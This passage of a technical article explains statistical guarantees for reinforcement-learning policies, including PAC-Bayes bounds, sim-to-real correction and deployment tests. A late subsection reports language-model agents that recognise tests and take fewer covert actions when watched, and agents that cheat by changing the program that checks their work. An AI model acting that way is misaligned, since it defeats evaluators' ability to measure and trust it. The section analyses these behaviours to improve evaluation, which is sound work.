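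In the first test, a simulated ground robot with a depth sensor had to drive among 20 to 40 cylinders. Majumdar and colleagues wrote 50 simple steering rules, gave them equal prior probability and used training to choose new probabilities. In a second version of this test, they trained the ten parameters of a steering rule directly. They also trained a neural network to choose where a robot arm should grasp an object, and a mixture of 100 steering rules for a small drone. All the guarantees hold with 99% confidence.

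| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed success rate | Success rate in new environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot, mixture of 50 rules | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| Ground robot, mixture of 50 rules | 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| Ground robot, ten parameters | 100 | 77.6% | 92.5% |
| Grasping, neural network | 2,000 objects | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Drone, mixture of 100 rules | 1,000 | 88.6% | 18 of 20 flights |

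With 100 environments, the ten-parameter rule did slightly better than the mixture but had a lower guarantee. A larger family of policies can contain better ones, but finding them may take the posterior further from the prior.

Part of the gap in the grasping test comes from computation. Nobody can average exactly over all network weights, so Majumdar and colleagues drew 1,000 networks from the posterior and added a margin for sampling error. If the training failure rate was about 18%, as in the test, this margin was about five percentage points. With 30,000 networks, it would be about one point.

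They also trained an identical network without the penalty, and it succeeded on about 78% of test objects, compared with 82% for the PAC-Bayes policy. This suggests that the penalty reduced overfitting, although the comparison includes only one trained policy of each kind.

The drone result is consistent with the guarantee but is weak evidence for it. Eighteen successes in 20 flights give a 95% lower bound of only 72% on the success rate. The flights also took place in a real netted area, while the guarantee is for the simulated environments used in training.

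### Installing a single policy

These guarantees apply to the average over policies drawn from ρ. Suppose 90% of the policies in a posterior succeed 95% of the time and the other 10% always fail. The average success rate is 85.5%, but an engineer who draws one policy and installs it permanently has a 10% chance of getting one that always fails.

Choosing the policy that looks best, instead of drawing one from the posterior, does not solve the problem. If the prior is continuous, a posterior concentrated on a single network has infinite KL divergence from it, so the bound is vacuous. Majumdar and colleagues leave deterministic policies to future work.

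Ghoddousi Boroujeni and colleagues use a version of the theorem that covers a single random draw. For costs between 0 and 1, and a number λ fixed in advance,

true cost of π ≤ training cost of π + [ ln( ρ(π)/μ(π) ) + ln(1/δ) ] / λ + λ/(8N)

with probability at least 1 − δ over both the data and the draw of π. They recommend λ = √(8N ln(1/δ)), which is 192 for N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01. If the logarithm of the ratio is 10, the penalty is 0.100, almost the same as the 0.097 for the average.

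The posterior that minimises the expected bound gives each policy a probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(−λ × training cost). At λ = 192, each extra percentage point of training cost reduces a policy's weight by 85%.

In the two-robot test, a controller drawn in this way had a slightly higher training cost than one trained without a prior (21.86 against 21.79) but a lower cost from new starting states (22.29 against 23.14). With it, the robots collided from 5.0% of the new states, compared with 5.8% for the other controller, a difference of only four collisions in 500.

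Two steps in this test weaken the formal guarantee. Ghoddousi Boroujeni and colleagues approximate the ideal posterior by a finite set of trained controllers. The theorem does not cover this approximation, because it makes the ratio ρ(π)/μ(π) infinite. They also tuned the spread of the prior by cross-validation. If this used the 30 training states, the prior was no longer independent of the data. Trying ten spreads fixed in advance, with δ/10 for each, would have avoided this problem and added only 2.3 to the logarithm.

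### Dependent steps and mixing time

Majumdar and colleagues treat each environment as one data point. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the individual steps of rollouts in a single environment. These steps are not independent. A robot that leans forward at step 100 is probably still leaning at step 101, so 500 consecutive steps carry less information than 500 independent ones.

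The mixing time measures how quickly a process forgets its past. Let t(ε) be the number of steps after which the state distributions from any two starting points differ by at most ε, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The theorem uses

τ = the smallest value of t(ε) × ( (2 − ε)/(1 − ε) )² over all ε from 0 up to 1

If the difference halves every ten steps, τ is about 90. It is never below 4.

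Suppose there are T independent rollouts of H steps, with rewards between 0 and R. Changing the reward at step h changes the average discounted return by at most γ^(h−1)R/T. An inequality that Paulin proved for Markov chains combines these limits with τ to show how far the average is likely to be from its expected value. Zitouni and colleagues then use the change-of-measure inequality to get a lower bound that holds for every posterior with probability at least 1 − δ:

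E_{π∼ρ}[ J(π) ] ≥ estimated return − √( R²(1 − γ^(2H)) / (T(1 − γ²)) × τ × [ KL(ρ‖μ) + ln(√2/δ) ] )

According to Zitouni and colleagues, the data required by an earlier PAC-Bayes bound from Fard and co-authors grew as 1/(1 − γ)⁴, a factor of 100 million at γ = 0.99. The corresponding factor in the new bound is 1/(1 − γ), or 100, but the data requirement also grows in proportion to τ.

The next table gives the penalty for 100 rollouts of 500 steps with γ = 0.99, δ = 0.1, KL = 10 and R = 1. The highest possible return is 99.3.

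| τ | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 4 | 5.0 |
| 90 | 23.9 |
| 1,000 | 79.7 |
| 2,000 | 112.7 (vacuous) |

An engineer can avoid using the mixing time by treating each rollout's return as one data point, as in the bound for environments. The penalty is then 27.5 for any τ. Using the individual steps is therefore better only if τ is below about 119, and at τ = 90 the gain is small.

### PB-SAC

PB-SAC is a training algorithm that Zitouni and colleagues built around their bound. It extends soft actor-critic, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and others (the critics) estimate returns. The posterior is a Gaussian distribution centred on the actor's weights. After every 20,000 training steps, the algorithm

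1. collects 100 new rollouts of 500 steps with the current policy and estimates the mixing time,
2. splits the rollouts into two sets,
3. uses the first set to adjust the posterior so that the bound improves,
4. calculates the certificate from the second set, and
5. freezes the actor while the critics adapt to the new posterior.

The prior moves gradually towards the posterior during training, which keeps the KL divergence from becoming very large. Moving the prior does not invalidate the certificate, because each update uses new rollouts.

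Zitouni and colleagues tested PB-SAC on four simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. Its returns were competitive with those of ordinary soft actor-critic. On HalfCheetah, the certificates became informative within 100,000 training steps, and on all four robots they rose as the policies improved. The paper plots the results as curves and gives no table of certified and measured values.

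The curves do not test whether the certificates are valid. Each certificate is the estimate in the formula minus the penalty, and the plots show that same estimate as the "empirical" return, so the certificate cannot be above it. A test of validity would compare each certificate with the average return over many further rollouts. A run of a million training steps also produces about 50 certificates, each with a permitted error rate of 10%, so an engineer should not pick the highest.

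### Assumptions behind the PB-SAC certificates

The mixing time is always finite when episodes have a fixed length, because each episode starts afresh. For 500-step episodes, τ is at most 2,000, but that is large enough to make the bound vacuous. Mixing can be this slow if a robot's friction is random but stays the same throughout an episode, because the process then depends on the same friction value until the next episode.

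τ is harder to know. Zitouni and colleagues estimate it from how quickly the correlation between rewards fades, and warn that too low an estimate makes the certificate overconfident. Suppose a robot turns left or right at the start, earns the same rewards on both routes for 400 steps, and then earns nothing on the left. The early rewards give no sign that the process still depends on the first turn. As precautions, Zitouni and colleagues also check the correlation between state features and keep the highest estimate so far. They tried fixed values of τ from 1 to 1,000 on HalfCheetah, although 1 is below the minimum their definition allows, and report that the certificates remained meaningful even at the high end.

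The importance weights are a more serious problem. The rollouts come from the current policy, but the certificate is for policies drawn from ρ, so the algorithm has to reweight the returns. Capping large weights is safe when returns cannot be negative, but Zitouni and colleagues use self-normalised weights, as in weighted importance sampling, and state without proof that these are conservative too. Self-normalising can raise the estimate, however. If two logged rollouts each return 100 and each have a weight of 0.1, ordinary importance sampling gives an estimate of 10, while self-normalising gives 100.

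The theorem also assumes that a change at step h affects the weighted return no more than it would affect an unweighted one. But changing a single action, even the last, can change the weight on the whole rollout, while the formula allows for almost no effect at the last step. The proof is sound for unweighted returns from the policy being certified, but it does not establish the certificates that PB-SAC reports.

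The certificate covers the average over ρ. PB-SAC also returns the actor at the centre of ρ, but an engineer who deploys only that actor has no guarantee on its performance.

### PAC-Bayes or fresh test data

Step 3 of PB-SAC does not use the second set of rollouts, so the posterior is already fixed when the algorithm calculates the certificate, and the KL term is unnecessary. The engineer could instead run 100 new rollouts, each with a policy drawn from ρ, and apply Hoeffding's inequality to their returns. For the settings in the table above, the margin would be 10.7, compared with 23.9 for the PAC-Bayes bound at τ = 90. This method does not need importance weights or a mixing time. When new rollouts are easy to collect, it is the better way to certify a finished policy, and the PAC-Bayes term is mainly useful as a training objective.

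The choice is less obvious when environments are scarce, because holding some out for testing leaves fewer for training. If the engineer holds out a fraction f of N environments, the PAC-Bayes penalty on all N is smaller than Hoeffding's margin on the held-out ones when

KL(ρ‖μ) < ln(1/δ)/f − ln(2√N/δ)

For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the limit on KL is 0.5 if the engineer holds out half the environments, 14 if they hold out a fifth, and 37 if they hold out a tenth. This comparison slightly favours held-out data, because a policy trained on fewer environments may be worse and the training cost is usually lower than the true cost.

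The mixture of 50 steering rules allows a more realistic comparison. The last column assumes that the engineer trains on half the environments, tests a newly drawn rule in each of the others, and sees failures at about the rate that Majumdar and colleagues measured.

| Environments in total | PAC-Bayes guarantee, all used for training | Typical Clopper–Pearson guarantee, half held out |
|---|---|---|
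| 100 | 82.2% | 78.5% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 88.3% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 90.7% |

The PAC-Bayes bound is clearly better only with 100 environments. It does well here because there are just 50 rules, so the KL divergence cannot exceed ln 50, or about 3.9.

For the grasping network, held-out data would probably have given a much higher guarantee. A success rate of 82% on 1,000 new objects gives a 99% lower bound of about 79%, compared with the PAC-Bayes guarantee of 70.6% from 2,000 training objects. Training on 1,000 objects and testing on the other 1,000 would have given a higher guarantee unless halving the training data reduced the success rate to below about 74%.

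An engineer can also combine the methods by using part of the data to choose the prior and the rest to calculate the bound. The posterior can then learn from all the data while staying close to the prior. If 500 of 1,000 environments are used for the bound and KL = 1, the penalty is 0.097, compared with 0.068 for an ordinary Hoeffding test on the same 500. Further training on those 500 is therefore worthwhile only if it brings the training cost on them at least 0.029 below the cost the ordinary test would have measured.

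## When the simulator, the environment distribution or the reward is wrong

A policy can pass a million simulated rollouts and then fail on a real robot because the simulator's floor has too much grip. It can also fail because the deployment environments are harder than the test environments, or because it collects reward without doing what its users want. More data from the same simulator, environments or reward function cannot reveal these errors. To get a valid bound, the engineer needs either an assumption about how large the error is or data from outside the test setting.

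### A limit on how much the environments change

Let D be the distribution of test environments and D′ the distribution of deployment environments. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Suppose this distance is at most ρ (here a distance, not a posterior) and returns lie between 0 and 1.

The violation risk is the probability of a single event, that J falls below the threshold B, so it rises by at most ρ:

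Pr_{D′}[ J < B ] ≤ Pr_D[ J < B ] + ρ

The mean of a quantity between 0 and 1 is the area under the curve Pr[J ≥ t] as t goes from 0 to 1. Each point on the curve falls by at most ρ, so the area does too:

E_{D′}[J] = ∫₀¹ Pr_{D′}[ J ≥ t ] dt ≥ ∫₀¹ ( Pr_D[ J ≥ t ] − ρ ) dt = E_D[J] − ρ

If returns lie between a and b, the mean falls by at most (b − a)ρ. Neither correction uses any data, so the confidence level stays the same.

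In the mixture of corridors, suppose one corridor in ten is bad in testing but one in four is bad in deployment. The total variation distance is 0.15. For B = 0.9, the violation risk rises from 0.10 to 0.25, the largest increase the formula allows. The mean falls from 0.85 to 0.76, a drop of less than 0.15, because a bad corridor still has a success rate of 0.33.

With the correction, the certified risk cannot fall below ρ, however many environments are tested. If the policy passes in all 300 test environments, the certified risk at 99% confidence is 0.015 without the correction and 0.065 with ρ = 0.05. If it passed in all of 4,603 environments, the corrected risk would still be 0.051.

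A limit on probability ratios can work better for rare failures. If no group of environments is more than C times as likely in deployment as in testing, the violation risk is at most C times as high. For C = 2, the risk of 0.015 rises to at most 0.03, although the total variation distance could be as large as 0.5.

### A robust PAC-Bayes bound

Majumdar and colleagues extend their PAC-Bayes bound to deployment distributions whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from D is at most a chosen limit κ. The ordinary theorem first gives an upper bound c on the expected cost under D. The robust bound is then the largest c′ that satisfies

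kl(c′‖c) ≤ κ

This works because reducing each environment to a single cost cannot increase the divergence between the two distributions.

They tested the bound on the ground robot that drives among cylinders. The cylinders' radii ranged from 0.10 to 1.10 metres, and the average radius was 0.11 metres larger in deployment than in training. They set κ to 0.0819, the divergence between the training and deployment distributions.

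| Training environments | Guaranteed success rate, training distribution | Guaranteed success rate, any distribution within κ | Measured success rate with larger cylinders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 89.3% | 72.4% | 91.9% |
| 1,000 | 91.1% | 76.2% | 92.0% |
| 5,000 | 93.0% | 80.3% | 91.8% |
| 10,000 | 93.4% | 81.5% | 92.0% |

The correction was necessary because the ordinary guarantee of 93.0% would have been too high. With 5,000 environments, even a policy trained on the larger cylinders succeeded in only 92.1% of them. But the robust guarantee is more than 11 percentage points below the measured rate, because it also covers distributions that concentrate on the environments where this robot collides. Unlimited training data would raise the robust guarantee only to about 83%.

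The total variation distance between the two distributions is about 0.15, so the simpler correction would reduce 93.0% to about 78%. Its advantage is that ρ would rise only slightly if deployment included even a few cylinders wider than 1.10 metres, whereas the divergence would become infinite and the robust bound vacuous.

### Why ρ is hard to measure

Majumdar and colleagues could calculate κ because they designed both distributions and changed only the radius. An engineer seldom knows either distribution. Schnitzer and colleagues leave it to future work to combine their certificates with a measured distribution shift.

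Samples from deployment can show that an assumed ρ is too small. If winds above 10 metres per second occur on 4% of test days and 9% of deployment days, and the samples are large enough to rule out chance, ρ is at least 0.05. But it could be much larger, because temperature, rain or something nobody recorded may also differ.

Samples generally cannot show that ρ is large enough. Suppose D is continuous and D′ chooses at random from a fixed list of a billion environments. The total variation distance is 1, because D gives the list a probability of 0. But if the list was a random sample from D, 1,000 environments from each distribution would look alike. The only sign of a difference would be a repeated environment in the sample from D′, and the chance of a repeat is about 1 in 2,000.

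If the engineer can run the policy in a sample of deployment environments, measuring its return there is easier than estimating ρ and gives a direct bound. Otherwise, ρ remains an assumption, but the engineer can still report the largest shift for which the policy is good enough. For instance, if the certified mean is 0.80 and the task requires 0.70, the policy is good enough for any ρ up to 0.10.

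### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Methods that assume a limit on the gap between simulation and reality have the same weakness. Chen and Weng (2026) point out in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* that the bounds from one such method, by Vincent and colleagues, are valid only if the assumed gap is correct. Prediction-powered inference measures the gap instead. Mandyam and colleagues used a version of it to correct synthetic trajectories in off-policy evaluation.

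Suppose an engineer runs the policy in n real environments and in simulated copies of the same environments. Let Y_i be the real score in environment i and f_i the simulated score. The engineer also runs the policy in N further simulated environments, which are much cheaper. The estimate of the real mean is

Ĵ = (1/N) Σ_j f_j + (1/n) Σ_i ( Y_i − f_i )

The first term is the average over the additional simulations. The second term, called the rectifier, corrects the simulator's average error. If the paired and additional environments come from the same distribution, the simulated averages cancel in expectation and the estimate is unbiased, however inaccurate the simulator is.

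For example, suppose 100 paired trials give these results:

| | Success in simulation | Failure in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Success in reality | 67 | 3 |
| Failure in reality | 13 | 17 |

The success rate is 0.70 in reality and 0.80 in simulation, so the rectifier is −0.10. If 10,000 further simulations also have a success rate of 0.80, the corrected estimate is 0.70. The table below gives lower bounds based on a normal approximation.

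| Data | Estimate | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulations alone | 0.80 | 0.793 |
| 100 real trials alone | 0.70 | 0.625 |
| 100 paired trials and 10,000 simulations | 0.70 | 0.636 |

The simulations alone precisely estimate performance in the simulator rather than in the real environment. Combining them with the paired trials gives the same precision as about 139 real trials alone, with 28% fewer real trials. More simulations would barely improve the precision, since nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the rectifier.

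Simulation helps only if Y − f varies less than Y. This requires the correlation between real and simulated scores to exceed

(standard deviation of f) / (2 × standard deviation of Y)

In the example, the correlation is 0.60, above the required minimum of 0.44. If the two scores were unrelated, the lower bound would fall to about 0.60, which is worse than ignoring the simulator. The engineer can reduce this risk by multiplying all the simulated scores by a number chosen in advance. With the best multiplier and unlimited simulations, a correlation of r reduces the number of real trials needed by a fraction r², or 36% here.

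### Savings on real robots

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a robot arm that picks up objects. Its version, SureSim, replaces the normal approximation with the betting method for bounded scores, so its intervals are valid with a finite number of trials. The experiments used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and a simulated copy of each built from a photograph. Scores ranged from 0 for no grasp to 1 for a complete success. Each 90% confidence interval used 60 paired evaluations.

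| Policy and starting positions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained to pick up a tomato, tested on other objects | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General-purpose policy π₀, four positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| General-purpose policy π₀, three positions | −0.05 | none |

For the first policy, the average width of the interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. The third result shows that the benefit is fragile. When Badithela and colleagues removed the hardest of the four starting positions, the correlation disappeared. The simulator had predicted that this position was harder than the others, but not which objects would cause difficulty in the three easier ones.

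Reducing chance differences between the paired trials can raise the correlation. Badithela and colleagues used the same random seeds in simulation and reality, and for each real starting position they averaged 20 simulations with slightly different object positions. They also offer a cautious version that allocates three quarters of the permitted error rate to SureSim and the rest to an interval from the real trials alone. Both intervals then hold simultaneously at the stated confidence, so the engineer can use whichever gives the better bound.

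The theorem requires the real objects and the additional simulated objects to come from the same distribution, but the additional ones came from a different collection, which the researchers filtered to resemble the real objects. If the policy scored 0.05 higher on average on the additional objects in simulation, the estimate with 60 pairs and 700 additional simulations would be about 0.046 too high, and real trials on the original objects would not reveal the error. An engineer can avoid this error by drawing all the environments first and then choosing at random which ones to test in reality.

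### Learned world models

Physics simulators take a lot of work to build, but with a learned world model an engineer can start a simulated episode from a single image. The model is a neural network that predicts what a robot's cameras will see after each action. Most studies judge these models by the correlation between predicted and real success rates across several policies. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), for example, treats this correlation as a key measure of agreement.

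A high correlation across policies between a world model's estimated success rates and the real ones does not give a lower bound on any policy's return. If the model overestimates every policy's success rate by 0.2, the correlation is perfect but every estimate is wrong. Prediction-powered inference needs a different correlation, computed across individual trials of one policy.

Reported correlations across policies are often high. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88, based on 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy, and *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) reports 0.87 after further training on real data. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions. With six policies, a standard 95% confidence interval for that correlation is about 0.85 to 0.998. The model in that paper also received each policy's action sequence in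 advance, so the test does not measure what happens when a policy reacts to the model's mistakes.

World models can underestimate or overestimate a policy's performance. In WEAVER's tests, models without the further training tended to underestimate it. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both models it compared made tasks easier than they were in reality. According to *DreamTrue* (2026), earlier models often showed a completed task after a failed grasp. DreamTrue's own model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator rather than a real robot.

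Settings that make a model faster can also change the policy rankings it produces. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), Octo ranked above OpenVLA in some models that generated each prediction in only two steps, but OpenVLA ranked higher on real robots.

World models may be least reliable when conditions become difficult. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared pairs of similar scenes in which a small change lowered the policy's success rate in a reference simulator. In 95.2% of cases, the world models predicted too small a drop. An engineer who used them to find the limits of safe operation would therefore tend to underestimate how sharply performance falls.

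A person or a program must also judge whether each predicted video shows a success. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that the evaluation includes the errors of both the world model and this judge. Prediction-powered inference can correct for both kinds of error if the engineer uses the same model and judge for the paired and additional simulations, and measures the real outcomes reliably.

The paired trials must use the policy that the engineer wants to certify. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), another survey, warns that a policy trained inside a world model may learn to exploit the model's errors. Suppose the rectifier for an older policy was −0.10, and the new policy learned a movement that the world model wrongly shows as a successful grasp. The new policy's success rate might be 0.95 in simulation but only 0.40 in real trials, and the old rectifier would give an estimate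 of 0.85.

### Guarantees that do not depend on the simulator

Chen and Weng use simulators without pairing them with real trials. Their method builds on the betting game for confidence sequences, in which a gambler's winnings are evidence against low values of J. The simulators help choose the bets, but only real outcomes change the gambler's money. A bad simulator therefore leads to bad bets, which make the bound looser but still valid.

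Before each real trial, the method averages the predictions of several simulators and uses this average to set the stake. After the trial, it gives more weight to the simulators that predicted the outcome well.

As a simplified example of how a simulator's accuracy matters, suppose 27 of 30 real trials succeed and the gambler relies on one simulator throughout.

| Simulated success rate | 95% lower bound on J |
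|---|---|
| 90% | 0.72 |
| 70% | 0.61 |
| 99% | 0.59 |
| No simulator, money spread evenly over all rates above the one being tested | 0.69 |

The optimistic simulator gives the lowest bound because the gambler loses so much money on the three failures. Using several simulators limits this loss, since the weight soon moves to the better ones. When the number of trials is fixed in advance, Clopper–Pearson gives a bound of 0.76 without any simulator, so betting is more useful for graded scores or when the engineer wants to stop early.

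Across synthetic data and real robot tests, Chen and Weng report intervals about 52% narrower than those of existing methods, and about 32% narrower with at most 30 real trials.

Trying a new policy in the real environment may be too dangerous, so Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, test it on data from a safe policy already running there. Their method, Dejavu, trains the candidate in a simulator, reweights the recorded costs by per-decision importance sampling, and calculates an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost. It approves the candidate if this bound is below a set limit. A poor simulator may produce candidates that need more data to pass, but it does not affect the guarantee.

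Dejavu's upper bound on cost assumes a known maximum importance weight. Dejavu caps any weight above that maximum, which underestimates the cost and can make an unsafe policy look safe. Suppose the existing policy takes a certain action 1% of the time, the candidate policy always takes it, and the action always costs 1. The correct weight is 100 and the candidate's expected cost is 1. With a cap of 10, the average weighted cost is 0.1, so the candidate could be accepted under a cost limit of 0.2.

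The average capped weight reveals this problem. Without capping, weights average 1, but here capping lowers the average to 0.1. Tangri and Calliess prove that, for a single step, the underestimate is at most the maximum cost times the average's shortfall from 1. This bound is 0.9 in the example, and adding it to the estimate gives the correct cost of 1. Over longer episodes, the engineer adds up the discounted shortfalls for every step. The average weight is also an estimate, so a guaranteed correction needs a margin for sampling error.

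Dejavu also limits the chance of approving even one unsafe policy over an unlimited series of updates. In the simplest version, the first test uses half of the permitted error rate, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on, so that the shares add up to the whole permitted rate. The full method passes on the share of a successful test to later tests, which lets them reach a decision with less data. The guarantee still assumes that the real environment stays the same and that nobody used the test data to train or choose the candidate policy.

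### Uncertainty about the reward

All the bounds so far concern the reward that the engineer recorded, which may not be what people wanted. One alternative is to infer the reward from people's preferences. In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown and Niekum (2019) developed B-REX, which calculates a lower bound from many plausible reward functions instead of one.

A person compares pairs of trajectories and says which is better. B-REX assumes that the probability of preferring trajectory j to trajectory i is

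e^{βR(τ_j)} / ( e^{βR(τ_i)} + e^{βR(τ_j)} )

where R(τ) is the total reward of a trajectory and β measures how reliable the preferences are. With β = 1, a trajectory worth 2 more than another wins 88% of comparisons.

The method has four steps:

1. Train a neural network on the preferences to describe each state by 65 features.
2. Treat the reward as a weighted sum of these features, and draw 100,000 sets of weights from the posterior distribution given the preferences.
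3. Run the policy to estimate the average total of each feature over an episode. Multiplying these totals by a set of weights gives the policy's expected return under that reward function.
4. Sort the 100,000 expected returns and report the fifth percentile.

This percentile is a credible bound, so it depends on the prior and on the model of how people choose. It also doesn't account for the sampling error in step 3, where Brown and Niekum used 30 rollouts.

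Brown and Niekum tested B-REX on Atari games without showing it the scores. For Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks, they trained it on 12 mediocre games, with preferences based on the hidden scores. They then evaluated several policies, including one that did nothing and so never released the ball.

| Policy | Mean return under the posterior | Fifth percentile | Actual average score |
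|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained, earliest version | 0.8 | −1.7 | 2.2 |
| Partly trained, latest version | 21.5 | 11.6 | 43.8 |
| Trained on the average reward function | 88.1 | 25.2 | 392.5 |
| Trained on the most probable reward function | 2,030.4 | 75.7 | 419.7 |
| Does nothing | 6,256.2 | −134.9 | 0 |

The do-nothing policy had by far the highest mean return, because its episode lasted 99,994 steps and the average reward function gave about 0.06 for each. But the preferences provided little evidence about the value of waiting. At least 5% of the sampled reward functions gave waiting a slightly negative value, which added up to a large loss over the long episode. Ranking the policies by their fifth percentile instead of their mean would have put this one last.

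B-REX does not determine the scale of the true reward, so its percentiles are not in game points, and a bound of 11.6 does not mean that the policy will score at least 11.6. The bound can therefore be used to compare policies, but not to show that one reaches a required score. It also ranked policies less reliably in some of the other games. Brown and Niekum suspect that the features overfitted the original preferences.

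### Rewards outside the model

The fifth percentile is useful protection only if the set of possible reward functions includes one close to the true one. Suppose a cleaning robot's reward model has two features, dirt removed and time taken, but its owner also cares about broken vases. No vase breaks in the training trajectories. A policy that cleans quickly but breaks two vases may then get a return between 9 and 10 under every sampled reward function, while its true return is −10.

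More preferences about the same trajectories would narrow the posterior and probably raise the fifth percentile, but they would not reveal the missing feature. If the model did include broken vases, the data would provide no information about their weight. The posterior would then include positive and negative weights as large as the prior allows, and the fifth percentile would be low.

An engineer could instead assume that the reward model is wrong by at most e at each step. The true expected discounted return is then at least the calculated return minus e/(1 − γ). For e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the two returns differ by at most 1. But preferences about the training trajectories cannot establish this bound in states that those trajectories never visit. A better check is to show people trajectories from the policy under evaluation, where the broken vases would be visible.

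### Agents that recognise tests or exploit the scorer

Reinforcement learning is also used to train language-model agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and running software. These agents can notice clues that they are being tested, such as invented company names or unusually simple files. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use, even though its policy has not changed.

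*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, September 2025) found that the models often mentioned being tested in their written reasoning, and that they took fewer covert actions, such as hiding relevant information, when they recognised a test. A low rate of covert actions in tests may therefore understate the rate in real use.

Suppose an agent behaves acceptably 99% of the time when it classifies a task as a test and 90% otherwise. It classifies 80% of tests and 10% of real tasks as tests, so it behaves acceptably 97.2% of the time in testing and 90.9% in deployment. Ten thousand tests would give a lower bound of about 97%, which is valid for testing but higher than the true rate in deployment.

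The total variation correction applies here, but it is often too large to leave a useful bound. Suppose a classifier receives test and deployment tasks in equal numbers and labels 80% of them correctly. The best possible accuracy is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the total variation distance, so ρ must be at least 0.6. A lower bound of 0.97 in testing would then give a lower bound of at most 0.37 in deployment. If the clues distinguish test tasks from deployment tasks perfectly, ρ is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

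Engineers can make tests more realistic, or calculate a separate bound for tests in which the agent does not mention being tested. Neither guarantees performance in deployment, because an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it. Reviewing a random sample of real tasks avoids this problem, provided that the review gives the agent no sign that it is being checked.

An agent can also get a high score without completing the task, for example by changing the program that checks its work. Its score then depends on how the evaluators count such attempts, as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

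Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats successfully on 20 and fails the other 20.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Count as success | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Leave out | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Count as failure | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Each of the three bounds is valid for its own success rate, but only the last bounds the probability that the agent completes a task honestly. Leaving out the attempts where the agent cheated gives the success rate on the remaining tasks, which may be easier than the ones left out. More tests would narrow each margin but would not bring the three success rates closer together.

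Evaluators may also miss some of the cheating. Prediction-powered inference can correct for this if people carefully review a random sample of the runs. The automatic score is used in place of the simulation result, and the reviewers' judgement in place of the real trial. Suppose the scorer passes 80% of 10,000 runs. If reviewers check a random sample of 100 runs and overturn 20 passes and no failures, the corrected estimate is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. The correction covers only the cheating that reviewers can recognise.

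## Deciding whether to deploy a policy

An engineer can use a lower bound as a deployment test by first choosing a required performance level B and an error rate δ. The engineer then trains a policy on one part of the data and uses the other part to calculate a lower bound L on the policy's expected performance J, with confidence 1 − δ. If L is at least B, the engineer deploys the policy. Otherwise the result is "no solution found" and the current policy stays in place. A policy with J below B can pass only if L is greater than J, which happens with probability at most δ.

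### From a log to a decision

Suppose a warehouse robot's current policy chooses between two grips with equal probability and picks up 60% of items. An engineer has a log of 2,500 attempts and wants to know whether a policy that chooses the grip by the item's shape would pick up more than 60%, so B is 0.60.

1. She sets aside 500 random attempts for training and keeps 2,000 for the test.
2. She trains a policy on the 500 attempts and then makes no further changes to it.
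3. She counts the test attempts in which the robot used the grip the new policy would have chosen and picked up the item. There are 640.
4. Each of these gets an importance weight of 2, because the coin toss selects that grip half the time. The other attempts score 0, so the estimate is 2 × 640 / 2,000 = 0.64.
5. The Clopper–Pearson 95% lower bound for 640 successes in 2,000 is 0.3028. Doubling it gives L = 0.606, which is above 0.60, so she deploys the policy.

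Now suppose she trained five policies and tested them all on the same 2,000 attempts. To keep the total error rate at 0.05, she has to calculate each bound with an error rate of δ/5 = 0.01. The chance that at least one bound is false is then at most 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, even though the results depend on the same data. At 99% confidence, the bound for the policy with 640 successes is 0.592, so it fails. A policy with 680 successes would pass either way, with a bound of 0.645 if tested alone and 0.631 as one of five.

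She could instead rank the five policies on the training data and test only the top one, with the full δ. But an estimate from 500 attempts has a standard error of about 0.04, so she may not pick the best policy. Testing all five lowers each bound by about 0.014, which is worthwhile if choosing on the training data would reduce the success rate by more than that. This reduction in the bound grows slowly with the number of policies tested.

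The example treats the current policy's success rate as exact. If the engineer knows it only from the 2,000 test attempts, 1,200 of which succeeded, she could compare a 97.5% lower bound for the new policy with a 97.5% upper bound for the current one. The new policy with 640 successes would fail this comparison because its lower bound, 0.599, is below the current policy's upper bound, 0.622.

Bounding the difference directly is better. The weighted return minus the actual return is 1 if the robot succeeded with the new policy's grip, −1 if it succeeded with the other grip, and 0 if it failed. The average is (640 − 560) / 2,000 = 0.04, and a normal approximation gives a 95% lower bound of about 0.01, so the new policy passes. This bound is tighter because much of the uncertainty that widened the separate bounds cancels.

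### High-confidence policy improvement

Thomas and colleagues automated this procedure in high-confidence policy improvement. The method takes the required level, δ, and a set of trajectories, each labelled with the policy that produced it. It uses a fifth of the trajectories to search for a candidate policy and the rest to test it.

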